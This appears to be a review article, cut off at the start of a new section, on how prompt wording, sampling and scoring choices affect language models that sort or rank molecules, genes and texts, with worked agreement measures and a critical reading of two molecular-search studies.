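# Prompt sensitivity and reproducibility when language models sort or rank scientific items

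## What it means to have a language model sort or rank scientific items

A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to respond in writing to a written instruction, called a prompt. Researchers in chemistry, biology and the social sciences now use these models to sort or rank molecules, synthesis recipes, genes, papers and passages of text. They describe a criterion in ordinary language, paste in a list of items, and ask the model to group or order them. The method is easy to set up because it needs no training examples and no formula for the criterion. It has two weaknesses, which are easy to confuse. The answer may change when a researcher rewords the prompt, switches the rating scale or sends the identical prompt again, and an answer that stays the same may still be wrong.

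A short prompt for sorting molecules might read like this:

> You are an experienced electrochemist. Sort the molecules below by redox potential, that is, by how readily each one takes up electrons. Electron-withdrawing groups such as cyano raise the potential, and electron-donating groups such as methoxy lower it. Use five groups: 0 = very low, 1 = low, 2 = middling, 3 = high, 4 = very high. Give one line per molecule with its number and its group, and write nothing else.
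>
> 1. COc1ccccc1
> 2. N#Cc1ccccc1
> 3. FC(F)(F)c1ccccc1

The strings at the end are molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents atoms and bonds as a line of characters. The prompt has six parts. It opens with a role (the electrochemist) and then names the criterion, redox potential. The sentence about cyano and methoxy groups is the rubric, which gives plain-language guidance on how to judge the criterion. Next come the scale, from 0 to 4, and the answer format, one line per molecule and no other text. The molecules are the items, a term we will also use for recipes, genes and papers. *Informing Acquisition Functions via Foundation Models for Molecular Discovery* (Chen, Ramos and colleagues, 2025) used prompts with this structure on real molecules.

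A researcher can rewrite any of the first five parts and still mean to ask for the same judgement. These versions are called prompt variants, and prompt sensitivity is how much the labels or ranks change between them.

### Ways of asking

With the prompt above, the model sorts items into ordered groups, using a few labels that run from low to high. Every item gets a label and many items share one, so the answer is a coarse ranking with many ties. A prompt for unordered clusters looks similar, but the cluster numbers in the answer are only names. If the task is to group papers by theme, cluster 3 does not rank above cluster 1, and two answers can contain the same groups while numbering them differently throughout.

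In pointwise scoring, the model gets one item at a time and returns a score for it. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of items, which makes the approach practical for long lists. *RLPO* (2026), a paper on ranking customer reviews, points out that the scores may be poorly calibrated against one another because the model assesses each item in isolation.

Listwise ranking puts the whole list into one prompt and asks for it back in order. A template in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Cross-Lingual Retrieval* (2025) numbers the passages and requires the numbers in descending order of relevance, separated by greater-than signs, with no explanation. According to *ListK* (2026), which deals with sorting documents by a plain-language criterion, a listwise answer carries information about a log-linear number of pairwise comparisons, one that grows like $n \log n$ for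 $n$ items. For 20 items, that is about 86 comparisons. The same paper reports that general-purpose models are poor at listwise ranking because their training objectives do not suit it.

Pairwise comparison asks only which of two items is better. Each answer is simple, but there are $n(n-1)/2$ possible pairs, or 4,950 for a list of 100, and the researcher still has to turn the verdicts into an order. One option is to place the prompt inside a standard sorting algorithm, which picks the pairs it needs and skips the rest. Another is the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each item $i$ a strength $s_i$ and assumes that $i$ beats $j$ with probability

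$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}.$$

The researcher fits the strengths to the observed verdicts and reads them as scores.

Studies disagree about which of these methods works best. For ranking documents by relevance, *Precise Zero-Shot Pointwise Ranking with LLMs through Post-Aggregated Global Context Information* (2025) describes pairwise and listwise prompting as much better than traditional pointwise scoring. For political texts, *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reports that pairwise prompting with Bradley-Terry scores brought no overall improvement, and that pointwise scoring tended to work better at lower cost. Part of the difference may be that the second study's pointwise scores averaged the possible answers, weighted by the model's probability for each, which gives a finer scale than a single whole number. A result about one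 way of asking can't be assumed to hold for another without a test.

Finally, a researcher may ask for a selection, such as all genes in a table that pass a statistical threshold. The answer is then a set, with no order and no labels.

Several things can change a model's answer, whichever way it is asked. Models usually draw each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different replies. The answer can also depend on the wording of the rubric, the scale (five groups or ten, numbers or words), the required answer format, the order of the items in the list, and the version of the model. Item order is a known problem for listwise and pairwise prompts, where models tend to favour certain positions. *Precise Zero-Shot Pointwise Ranking with LLMs through Post-Aggregated Global Context Information* describes a remedy from earlier work, which is to shuffle the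 list several times, collect a ranking for each shuffle and merge the rankings.

### Repeating, rewording and checking

Three questions about such labels need separate answers: whether the model gives the same answer when the same prompt is repeated, whether it gives the same answer to equivalent prompts, and whether its answers match reference values. Reference values are the measured, computed or expert values used as the standard.

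Repetition is the easiest to test because it takes only a second run. Run-to-run variation is the change in labels or ranks between runs of an identical prompt. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran the same prompts three times on each of three openly available models. In one task, the models judged which of two chatbots did better in a conversation, or whether they tied. The most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3 percent of the conversations.

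Agreement between equivalent prompts takes more work to measure, because someone has to write the variants and check that they still mean the same thing. In *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2025) generated the variants with a paraphrasing program and kept the answer-format instruction fixed, so that any change in labels would reflect only the wording. They score this separately from agreement across repeated runs. A prompt can produce nearly the same labels on every run and still produce different ones after a mild paraphrase.

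Matching reference values is a question of validity: how well the judgements agree with what they are meant to measure. Stability bears on validity in one direction only. Barrie and colleagues observe that high stability is compatible with a model that is consistently right and with one that is consistently wrong, while low stability is a good sign that accuracy will be low as well. A little arithmetic makes this exact for labels that are either right or wrong. Suppose two runs agree on a share $a$ of the items. Where they disagree, at most one of them can be right. Their average accuracy is therefore at most

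$$\frac{1 + a}{2},$$

so two runs that agree on 60 percent of the items cannot average better than 80 percent accuracy. There is no matching lower limit. Two runs that agree on everything can both have an accuracy of zero.

Haldar and Hockenmaier also switched off random sampling, which makes a model give the same rating every time. At spotting summaries that contradicted their source article, all three models did slightly worse this way than in an average single run with sampling. Majority votes over three sampled runs did better than either. For Qwen3-32B, balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, was 79.2 percent without sampling and 80.6 percent by majority vote. The differences are small, but they don't suggest that forcing a model to repeat its judgements improves them.

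Validity also depends on how good the reference values are. Human ratings of a text's coherence are less reliable than laboratory measurements of a redox potential, which have modest error. In SummEval, a collection of rated summaries that Haldar and Hockenmaier used, chance-corrected agreement among the experts was only 0.41 in the first round of rating and reached 0.71 after a second round. A mismatch between a model's output and ratings like these doesn't necessarily mean the model is wrong.

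The first thing to check is whether the answer is usable at all. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) treats output validity as a separate dimension and counts the gene names in an answer that are not in the input table. Barrie and colleagues had a milder form of this problem in one task, where the model sometimes replied with a sentence about the topic instead of the requested numeric code. Measured stability looked far worse until they filtered out those replies. Studies should report how many unusable answers they drop, because the remaining items may be the easy ones.

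### Measures of agreement

Each measure below compares two answers about the same items. The answers can come from two runs, two prompt variants, or a model and the reference values. Let $y_i$ be the label of item $i$ in one answer, $\hat{y}_i$ its label in the other, and $n$ the number of items.

Exact agreement is the share of items with identical labels:

$$A = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i].$$

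The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. When one side consists of reference values, this measure is ordinary accuracy. It suits any task with fixed labels and is easy to read, but some of the agreement is due to chance, and how much depends on the labels. Haldar and Hockenmaier give an example with two labels, one covering 95 percent of the items. Two raters who assign labels at random in those proportions will agree on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$ of the items, so an observed agreement of 90 percent, though high, is slightly worse than chance.

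Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, writes it as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

The observed disagreement $D_o$ is the average distance between two labels for the same item. The expected disagreement $D_e$ is the average distance between any two labels in the whole pool, regardless of item. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 when the labels are unrelated to the items, and negative when disagreement exceeds chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing labels, so it is the natural choice for comparing ten runs or eight prompt variants at once, with each run or variant as a rater.

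The researcher has to choose the distance. For unordered labels, it is 0 for a match and 1 for anything else. For ordered groups, it is usually larger for labels that are further apart, as with the squared difference $(x-y)^2$. The conventional threshold for good agreement is 0.8, though Barrie and colleagues recommend no firm cut-off and treat a lower value as a reason to investigate. Short lists also call for some caution, because a single item can change alpha substantially. In an example from Hughes, four raters label twelve items and agree on almost all of them, but give one item four different labels. Alpha is 0.74 with that item and 0.86 without it.

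For selections the standard measure is the Jaccard index. If $S$ and $R$ are two sets of selected items,

$$J(S, R) = \frac{|S \cap R|}{|S \cup R|}.$$

Two lists of 20 genes that share 10 have a union of 30 and an index of 0.33, lower than most people would guess when half the genes are the same. The index also falls when one set is much larger than the other, even if the larger set contains the smaller one. For that reason Riasat adds the overlap coefficient, which divides the number of shared items by the size of the smaller set.

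Unordered clusters need a measure that does not depend on what the clusters are called. The adjusted Rand index achieves this by looking at pairs of items. Let $N = n(n-1)/2$ be the number of all pairs, $P$ the number of pairs that share a cluster in the first grouping, $Q$ the number that share one in the second, and $T$ the number that share one in both. Then

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{T - PQ/N}{(P+Q)/2 - PQ/N}.$$

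The term $PQ/N$ is the value of $T$ expected by chance from clusters of the given sizes. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs* (Warrens and van der Hoef, 2019) shows that large clusters dominate the result, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the cluster size. A cluster of 50 papers contributes 1,225 pairs and a cluster of 5 contributes 10, so the index will barely change if a model scatters the papers on a small research theme across the whole grouping.

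Hungarian accuracy takes another route to the same end. It renames the clusters in the most favourable way and then computes ordinary accuracy. In the notation of *DeepDPM* (2022), slightly adapted,

$$\text{Acc}_H = \max_{m} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[y_i = m(\hat{y}_i)],$$

where $m$ runs over all one-to-one assignments of the model's clusters to the reference groups. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) sets out the procedure. It starts from a table that counts how many items fall into each combination of cluster and reference group. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the largest total count, and dividing that total by $n$ gives the score. The paper reports the adjusted Rand index next to it as a cross-check that involves no matching.

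Rankings call for measures of order. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks, and without ties it reduces to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$. Kendall's tau counts pairs. If $C$ pairs stand in the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs in opposite order, then, again without ties,

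$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Lombardo (2025), in *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients*, derives rho and tau from one general formula. Rho uses the size of the rank differences and tau only their signs, so a single item placed at the wrong end of the list tends to lower rho more than tau. Neither gives extra weight to the top of the list, which is often the only part a chemist will act on. Weighted versions do, but Lombardo shows that they generally don't average zero over random orders, whereas rho and tau do. A small positive value of a weighted coefficient may therefore not indicate any real agreement unless the coefficient is corrected for this.

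Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order. With no ties, it equals $C/(C+D)$, and $\tau$ is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1. A pairwise accuracy of 0.75 is then the same result as a $\tau$ of 0.5, though it sounds better. Pairwise accuracy fits best when the model's job is to choose between candidates.

Ties complicate all of this, and ordered groups are full of them. If 100 molecules fall evenly into five groups, 950 of the 4,950 pairs tie. Scores can behave the same way: Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, found that quality scores for translations from a GPT-4 prompt tied on 47 to 70 percent of pairs, depending on the languages, while two conventional scoring programs tied on at most 1.3 percent. A researcher can count a tie as an error, give it half credit or leave the pair out. Deutsch and colleagues propose to count a tie as correct when the reference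 values tie as well and as wrong otherwise. For Kendall's tau the common adjustment is the variant tau-b,

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_y)(C + D + T_{\hat{y}})}},$$

where $T_y$ and $T_{\hat{y}}$ are the pairs that tie only in the reference values or only in the model's answer. When a model gives every item the same label, tau-b and rho are undefined. Analysis code often drops undefined values from an average without a warning, and the average then rises because the model failed to discriminate at all.

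### Five items, worked through

For example, five molecules, A to E, might have true groups 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model might respond to a prompt by labeling them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4. The model has put A to D one group too high, but E is still in the correct group because 4 is the highest available.

Only E has the right label, so exact accuracy is 0.2, the expected score for random guessing among five groups. Hungarian accuracy is computed after renaming the model's group 1 as 0, group 2 as 1 and group 3 as 2. Its group 4 contains both D and E but can match only one true group, so one of the two counts as wrong and the score is 0.8. Nine of the ten pairs are in the right order, and D and E are tied. Pairwise accuracy is 0.9 if the tie counts as an error, 0.95 if it gets half credit and 1.0 if the pair is excluded.

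Now suppose another prompt returns 4, 0, 3, 1 and 2. The molecule with the lowest potential sits in the highest group, and the one with the highest potential sits in the middle. The rank differences are 4, 1, 1, 2 and 2 if the signs are left aside, their squares add up to 26, and

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \cdot 26}{5 \cdot 24} = -0.3.$$

Yet Hungarian accuracy is 1.0. Each molecule has its own group, so the groups can always be renamed to make every label correct.

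| Measure | Labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 | Labels 4, 0, 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy | 0.2 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, unordered labels | 0.08 | −0.13 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | 0.80 | −0.17 |
| Jaccard index for the items in group 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Adjusted Rand index | 0 | 1 (by convention) |
| Hungarian accuracy | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.97 | −0.3 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.95 | −0.2 |
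| Pairwise accuracy, tie as error | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The two values of alpha in the first column differ only in the distance function. The unordered version counts a miss by one group the same as a miss by four, which makes the model look useless. With squared differences, the same labels just reach the conventional threshold. The adjusted Rand index doesn't help here because no two molecules share a true group, so the model has no pairs to recover.

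Which of these numbers matters depends on the chemist's goal. The labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 are nearly ideal for picking the most promising molecules for the next experiment. But if the chemist plans to test everything that truly belongs in group 3 or above, the same labels would wrongly include C.

The second prompt's perfect Hungarian score is partly due to the tiny example. With one molecule per true group, the score is the number of different labels in the answer divided by five, so random labels would average about 0.67. Larger groups bring that chance level down towards 0.2, but Hungarian accuracy still ignores the order of the labels by design. If a model sorts 100 molecules into exactly the right five groups but attaches the labels in reverse, Hungarian accuracy is still 1.0 while rho is −1. The measure therefore suits unordered groups, such as themes of papers, but cannot validate an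 ordered scale by itself. Chen and colleagues, whose five groups run from low to high, report it alongside Spearman's rho and pairwise accuracy.

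## Sorting molecules into five property groups

Chen and colleagues sort molecules into five groups for LLMAT, a search method meant to find the best molecule in a long list with few tests. LLMAT obtains the property value of one molecule at a time and uses all the values so far to choose the next. If the tested members of a group are clearly worse than those of other groups, the method can skip the rest of that group.

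The study covers six lists of molecules, ranging from 392 photoswitches to 10,449 candidate kinase inhibitors, and each list has its own property and prompt. The property values come from physics simulations, so "testing" a molecule means looking up its simulated value. Grouping all six lists once, about 34,000 molecules in total, cost $2.59 with GPT-4o and $0.47 with Qwen3-Plus.

### The redox prompt and the photoswitch prompt

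The redox prompt has the same parts as the sample prompt above. The role is just "a chemist". The criterion is redox potential, and the scale runs from 0 for extremely low through low, medium and high to 4 for extremely high. The rubric then lists five things to look at:

- the number and type of electron-withdrawing groups, such as nitro, cyano and halogens
- the number and type of electron-donating groups, such as methoxy and hydroxyl
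- where these groups sit on aromatic rings
- functional groups that contain sulfur
- how polar the molecule is, judging by its fluorine, oxygen and nitrogen atoms

After the rubric, the prompt contains an instruction to evaluate the potential "qualitatively", then the answer format (only the molecule's number and its label), and finally the molecules.

This rubric names the relevant features but not the direction in which each one pushes the potential, so the model has to supply that chemistry from its training. The prompt for laser materials is more helpful because it states that longer conjugation (a longer run of alternating single and double bonds) increases the property. The redox scale also has no numbers, so "high" could mean high for this list or high for organic molecules in general. If a researcher sends a long list in batches, the same molecule might get a different label depending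 on the other molecules in its batch. The prompt doesn't name a reference electrode either. Chemists always state a potential relative to some electrode, and switching from the standard hydrogen electrode to a lithium one adds about 3 volts to every value. This doesn't change the order of the molecules, but it greatly changes any number a model might produce.

The photoswitch prompt instead uses groups with fixed boundaries. Photoswitches are molecules that change shape under light, and the property is the wavelength at which they absorb it in one particular electronic transition. The groups are 200–300 nanometres (group 0), 300–400 (group 1), 400–500 (group 2), 500–700 (group 3) and 700–1000 (group 4). A molecule's correct label therefore does not depend on the rest of the list, and anyone with a measured spectrum can check it. However, the model must get the absolute wavelength roughly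 right. A model that put every wavelength 100 nanometres too low would still order the molecules correctly but mislabel most of them.

Fixed boundaries also don't suit scoring against equal-sized reference groups. Suppose 70 percent of the molecules in a list absorb between 300 and 400 nanometres and the rest between 400 and 500. A model that follows the boundaries perfectly fills two groups and leaves three empty. Against five equal-sized reference groups, its Hungarian accuracy would be only 0.4, because each of its two groups can match just one reference group, which holds 20 percent of the list.

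Two of the other prompts could mislead anyone validating the labels. In the kinase prompt, group 4 has the highest affinity for the protein, but the simulated value is a docking score, which LLMAT minimises because a lower score means tighter binding. Perfect labels would therefore have a rank correlation of −1 with the raw scores unless one of the scales is reversed. The solvation prompt has a group for "extremely low" solvation energy. These energies are usually negative, so the phrase could describe a molecule that interacts very strongly with the solvent or one that hardly interacts with it.

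### Agreement with the reference groups

To check the labels, Chen and colleagues divided the molecules by their true values into five reference groups of equal size and compared three models in two ways. In direct grouping, the model assigns the labels itself. In grouping by predicted value, the model estimates the property's numerical value, and the researchers convert it into a label using the boundaries of the reference groups. They scored the numerical estimates with $R^2 = 1 - E/E_0$, where $E$ is the sum of the squared errors and $E_0$ is the same sum if every estimate were the average true value. The score is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for estimates that do only as well as the average, and negative for estimates that do worse.

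| Model | $R^2$ of estimates | Spearman's rho, direct | Spearman's rho, by estimate | Pairwise accuracy, direct | Pairwise accuracy, by estimate | Hungarian accuracy, direct | Hungarian accuracy, by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −6.0 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −88.0 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-Plus | −0.9 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

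The direct labels of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Plus are pretty good as a coarse ranking. At most about half of the molecules land in the right group, but a rho of 0.8 means most of the misses must be small. GPT-4o does clearly worse. For all three models, direct grouping beats grouping by estimate on every measure. This shared pattern matters more than the differences between the models, because all three are now old.

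Chen and colleagues don't name the dataset behind these numbers. They probably come from the redox list, which is used both in the three-molecule example that introduces them and in a later search test with the same three models. This evidence doesn't justify expecting a rho of 0.8 for kinase inhibitors or laser dyes. For GPT-4o, Chen and colleagues plot the true values within each group on all six lists. They describe obvious differences between the group averages on three of them (redox potential, solvation energy and photovoltaic efficiency).

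They don't state how they count ties either, but Gemini's score of 0.908 limits the possibilities. With five labels, at least a fifth of all pairs in a long list must share a label. Measured against the underlying values, pairwise accuracy can't exceed 0.80 if ties count as errors, or 0.90 if they get half credit. So the calculation must have left out at least some tied pairs, or given full credit to pairs that also tie in the reference groups. In both cases, the score does not mean that the model correctly orders 91 percent of all possible pairs of molecules.

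### Order without numbers?

Chen and colleagues conclude from the gap between the two methods that language models "capture relative ordering directly rather than through numerical prediction". The experiment doesn't support this claim, because the researchers grouped the models' estimates using the boundaries of the true groups. If a model underestimates every molecule by a similar amount, most of its estimates will fall into the lowest group, even if it has ordered the molecules perfectly.

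Their own example shows this. They asked GPT-4o for the redox potentials of three molecules, and separately asked it to sort the same three into groups. Its estimates were all too low, by 0.44 to 1.38 volts, but they were in the right order. Now treat each molecule as its own reference group and put the boundaries halfway between the true values, at 2.17 and 3.09 volts:

| | True potential (V) | GPT-4o's estimate (V) | Group by estimate | GPT-4o's direct label |
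|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule 2 | 1.54 | 1.10 | lowest | 1 |
| Molecule 1 | 2.80 | 1.42 | lowest | 2 |
| Molecule 3 | 3.38 | 2.00 | lowest | 4 |

All three estimates fall below the first boundary, so grouping by estimate produces a three-way tie, while the direct labels are in the correct order. GPT-4o's estimates are also in the correct order, but grouping them loses that order. The $R^2$ of these three estimates is −1.3, so a negative $R^2$ is compatible with a perfect ranking.

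The same thing can happen on a long list. If a model's estimates are perfect except for a constant shift $b$, then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{b^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true values. GPT-4o's $R^2$ of −6.0 corresponds to a shift of 2.65 standard deviations. Suppose the true values follow a bell curve and a model underestimates every one of them by exactly that much. About 96 percent of the estimates then fall into the lowest of the five groups. Hungarian accuracy comes out at 0.23 and rho at about 0.27, from a model whose ranking is flawless. These are close to the actual results for grouping by estimate with GPT-4o (0.25 and 0.15) and Gemini (0.22 and 0.26).

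This doesn't prove that a shift caused the problem. Gemini's $R^2$ of −88 means a typical error of more than nine standard deviations, which might come from a different reference electrode, a mix-up of volts and millivolts, or a few absurd values. But heavy ties would explain why Gemini's pairwise accuracy by estimate, 0.72, is not far below GPT-4o's 0.77 for direct grouping, while its rho is only about half as large. If the calculation leaves out tied pairs, putting many molecules in one group would lower rho a lot and pairwise accuracy much less. Both measures are low for GPT-4o's estimates, so they may really be badly ordered.

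A fairer test would be easy to run on the same data, either by computing Spearman's rho for the raw estimates or by dividing them into five equal groups at their own boundaries. A constant shift in the estimates would affect neither result. If direct grouping still did much better, the claim about direct ordering would have some support. The existing comparison does show that someone who wants five groups is better off asking for them directly than asking for numbers and applying thresholds taken from another source.

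The datasets are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Chen and colleagues take the negative $R^2$ as a sign that the models do not reproduce the stored values, though they accept that coarse trends may have leaked. But a model that recalled the values on a different reference scale would also get a negative $R^2$, so this result is weaker evidence against memorisation than it seems.

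### Four versions of the redox prompt

Chen and colleagues tested prompt sensitivity on the redox list. They had ChatGPT write three alternatives to the original prompt, and all four versions end with the same instruction on how to format the answer.

The first alternative is a close paraphrase that keeps the same five features and five named levels. The second turns the rubric into a procedure: identify the electron-withdrawing and electron-donating groups, determine their positions, note any sulfur, assess polarity, and infer the potential from these observations. It names only the two ends of the scale. The third asks a specialist in structure–property relationships to weigh withdrawing against donating groups, adds resonance effects to the rubric, and also names only the ends of the scale.

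The third alternative also contradicts itself. It tells the model to "explain your reasoning" and, a line later, to give only numbers and labels with no additional text. A model might drop the explanation, or it might write one and produce output that a script can't read. ChatGPT probably wrote the request for reasoning, and the fixed format line was probably added later without anyone noticing the conflict. It is therefore doubtful whether the third alternative is strictly a prompt variant, because a disagreement between its labels and the original ones could come from the contradiction rather than the wording.

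Chen and colleagues plot how much the labels disagree between prompts and how many molecules each prompt puts into each group. They also run the LLMAT search with each of the four sets of labels and find that its performance "remains largely consistent". This is only weak evidence that the labels themselves are stable, because LLMAT uses them in a way that lets them disagree a good deal without affecting the search.

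LLMAT does not trust the labels. It begins by testing ten molecules drawn evenly from the groups, so two from each, and after that it lets the test results decide whether any group deserves to go. First comes Welch's ANOVA, a statistical test of whether the group averages differ at all, which does not assume that the values spread equally widely in every group. If they do differ, the Games-Howell test compares the groups two at a time. For groups $i$ and $j$ with averages $\bar{y}_i$ and $\bar{y}_j$, variances $s_i^2$ and $s_j^2$, and $n_i$ and $n_j$ tested molecules, it computes

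$$t_{ij} = \frac{\bar{y}_i - \bar{y}_j}{\sqrt{s_i^2/n_i + s_j^2/n_j}}$$

and converts this into a p-value that takes the number of groups into account. LLMAT drops a group only if it is significantly worse at a threshold that the researcher sets, such as 0.01 or 0.05.

With this filter, the names of the groups don't matter. If one prompt labels the promising molecules 0 and another labels them 3, the tests lead to the same decision. Labels unrelated to the property also do limited damage, because the group averages will be about equal, the tests will usually find no difference, and LLMAT will continue with the whole list.

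The filter is also very unlikely to drop anything at the start. With two tested molecules in each of five groups and equal variances, two group averages must differ by about 7.7 within-group standard deviations for the Games-Howell test to reach significance at 0.05. The labels are therefore very unlikely to do harm until LLMAT has collected more data. At a threshold of 0, which Chen and colleagues use for several of their molecular representations, the filter never drops anything, and the groups only influence which ten molecules come first.

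Chen and colleagues credit the statistical filter for the stability of the search. Their other results support a simpler explanation, which is that the groups don't matter much to the search. They measure progress as the share of the distance covered from the best starting molecule to the best molecule on the list, and add it up over 100 rounds, for a maximum of 99. Averaged over the six lists, the total was 82.4 with groups from a language model and 80.5 with no groups, each with a standard error of about 1.5. Groups from K-means, a standard algorithm that clusters molecules by similarity without using the property, gave 80.2.

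The prompt comparison used the redox list, where the language model's groups scored 0.9 percentage points lower in average progress than K-means groups. The language model's largest gains over K-means were 5.8 points on kinase inhibitors and 4.8 on photovoltaics, but none of the differences was statistically significant. If replacing the language model with K-means hardly changes the outcome on a list, rewording the prompt can't be expected to change it either. The kinase inhibitor list would have been a more informative test of the four prompts.

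The comparison also covers only one property and four prompts. The prompts differ in role, rubric, scale wording and procedure all at once, so a disagreement can't be attributed to any one of these. Chen and colleagues describe no repeated run of an identical prompt. Some of the plotted disagreement is presumably run-to-run variation, but there is no way to tell how much. Repeat runs would have been cheap to add, since a GPT-4o pass over the redox list costs about ten cents and takes a little over three minutes.

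These points don't count against LLMAT's design, which uses ordinary statistics to let measured data overrule the labels. That seems like the right way to use labels of uncertain quality, and it may work better than giving the data to the language model. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu tested agents built on openly available language models that receive experimental results and propose the next experiment, in genetics and in molecular search. When they replaced the true results with randomly shuffled ones, the agents did just as well, which means the agents had not been using the results.

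However, the filter compares group averages, so it can discard the single best molecule, which the search is meant to find, if the rest of its group is poor. Chen and colleagues find that stricter filtering reduces performance somewhat, more with K-means groups than with those from a language model. The stability of the LLMAT search also doesn't extend to other uses of the labels. A chemist who buys everything in group 4, for example, depends on the labels being right.

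### Scores, rankings, classes and duels

In *LLM-to-Flow Distillation*, De Santi, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) extended the question beyond redox potentials, testing in three fields whether newer language models are better at relative judgements than at absolute ones. They wanted a language model to supervise the training of a second model that generates peptides or molecules, and first needed to know which form of judgement was most useful.

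The study tested Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. For peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, the criterion was the hydrophobic moment, which measures how strongly the water-repelling and water-attracting parts separate onto opposite sides when the chain coils into a helix. For inorganic crystals, it was thermodynamic stability, computed as the energy above that of the most stable competing materials. For small molecules, it was MolLogP, an estimate of how much a molecule prefers an oily solvent to water. Programs computed all the reference values. The models received only a representation of each candidate, with no tools, examples or typical ranges for the property.

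De Santi and colleagues compared four ways of asking:

- **Scoring.** The model gives each candidate a number from 1 to 100, with larger gaps in score for larger gaps in the property.
- **Ranking.** The model orders the whole list from best to worst. It may declare ties.
- **Batch classification.** The model labels each candidate positive, negative or "abstain". Every positive candidate then counts as better than every negative one.
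- **Pairwise comparison.** The model picks the better of two candidates, or neither. De Santi and colleagues call this a duel.

The scores did not reliably show how far apart two candidates were. De Santi and colleagues rescaled the true values to run from 1 to 100 and found that the gap between two candidates' scores was often very different from the gap between their true values. All four methods still ordered pairs of candidates with accuracy above chance. Scoring, ranking and classification matched the accuracy of the duels and in some settings exceeded it. De Santi and colleagues plot the accuracies but give no figures in the text, so the methods could be anywhere from barely useful to excellent.

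The duels were by far the most expensive because their number grows with the square of the list's length. Comparing 100 candidates takes 4,950 duels, but classifying them takes only 100 labels. If a model labels 40 candidates positive and 40 negative and abstains on the rest, those labels imply 1,600 comparisons. De Santi and colleagues chose batch classification for this reason.

They summarise the result as language models being more reliable "in relative than absolute terms". This could mean that the order of a model's answers is more trustworthy than their size, or that researchers should ask comparative questions. The experiment supports the first reading well, since the scores gave a good ranking even though they failed as measurements. The evidence is, if anything, against the second, because the duel, the most purely comparative question, was no more accurate than a request for scores.

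Even the scores were not fully absolute judgements. De Santi and colleagues call the scoring "independent", but the prompt presents several candidates together, and the instructions warn against automatically giving 1 and 100 to the worst and best "in a batch". A model could easily compare the candidates before scoring them. A strict test of pointwise scoring would show the model one candidate at a time.

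The test's design also partly explains why the scores fail as measurements. The models were told only that 1 meant "extremely poor" and 100 meant "extremely strong", while the true scale depended on the range of values in the data, which they were never shown. A chemist in the same position would get the size of the gaps wrong too. As with the redox task, the researchers compare the answers with a scale the model never saw, so only the order is meaningful. Asking for MolLogP in its ordinary units would be a better test of whether these models know magnitudes. The redox estimates suggest that older models often don't, at least for that property.

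Accuracy is also hard to compare across the four methods because they may not decide the same pairs. A duel between two nearly equal candidates is hard, and a model that picks a winner will often be wrong. Batch classification avoids many of those pairs, because similar candidates tend to get the same label, which implies no preference between them. Suppose a judge can perfectly tell the upper half of a list from the lower half but knows nothing else. With classification, this judge scores 100 percent on the pairs it decides, which are about half of all pairs. If it has to decide every pair, it guesses on the other half and scores about 75 percent with the same knowledge. The accuracy comparison therefore means little without the share of pairs for which each method gives a preference, which De Santi and colleagues do record.

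The peptide task is also described inconsistently. The main text and the prompt give the hydrophobic moment as the criterion, but the appendix gives mean hydropathy, the average water-repellence of the whole chain. These are different properties, and the prompt tells the model not to judge by mean hydropathy. If the reference values were mean hydropathy, the models' peptide answers were scored against the wrong property. The crystal and small-molecule results don't have this problem.

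When De Santi and colleagues applied the method, they added a check that the LLMAT prompt comparison lacks. The language model labels every candidate twice, in separate calls, with the order shuffled if candidates are presented in batches. Only candidates labeled positive both times or negative both times enter the training data. This filters out labels that depend on chance or on position in the list, but not labels that are wrong in the same way both times.

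The trained generators give some indirect evidence that the labels were informative. When the goal was anticancer peptides, a predictor not used in training gave the original generator's peptides an average score of 26 percent and the trained generator's 54 percent. The best competing method, which directly optimised a different anticancer predictor, reached 36 percent. But the language model also chose a series of easier intermediate goals, so the improvement can't be credited to the labels alone. The scores are also predictions, without laboratory measurements to confirm them.

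## Ranking synthesis recipes and molecular shapes

Chen et al. and De Santi et al. show that language models can rank molecules fairly well, but their tests don't show what the models base their rankings on. Two studies from late 2026, one on synthesis recipes and one on molecular shapes, come closer to showing this. In both, the models relied heavily on one simple cue that is usually right.

### Eight oxides in a furnace

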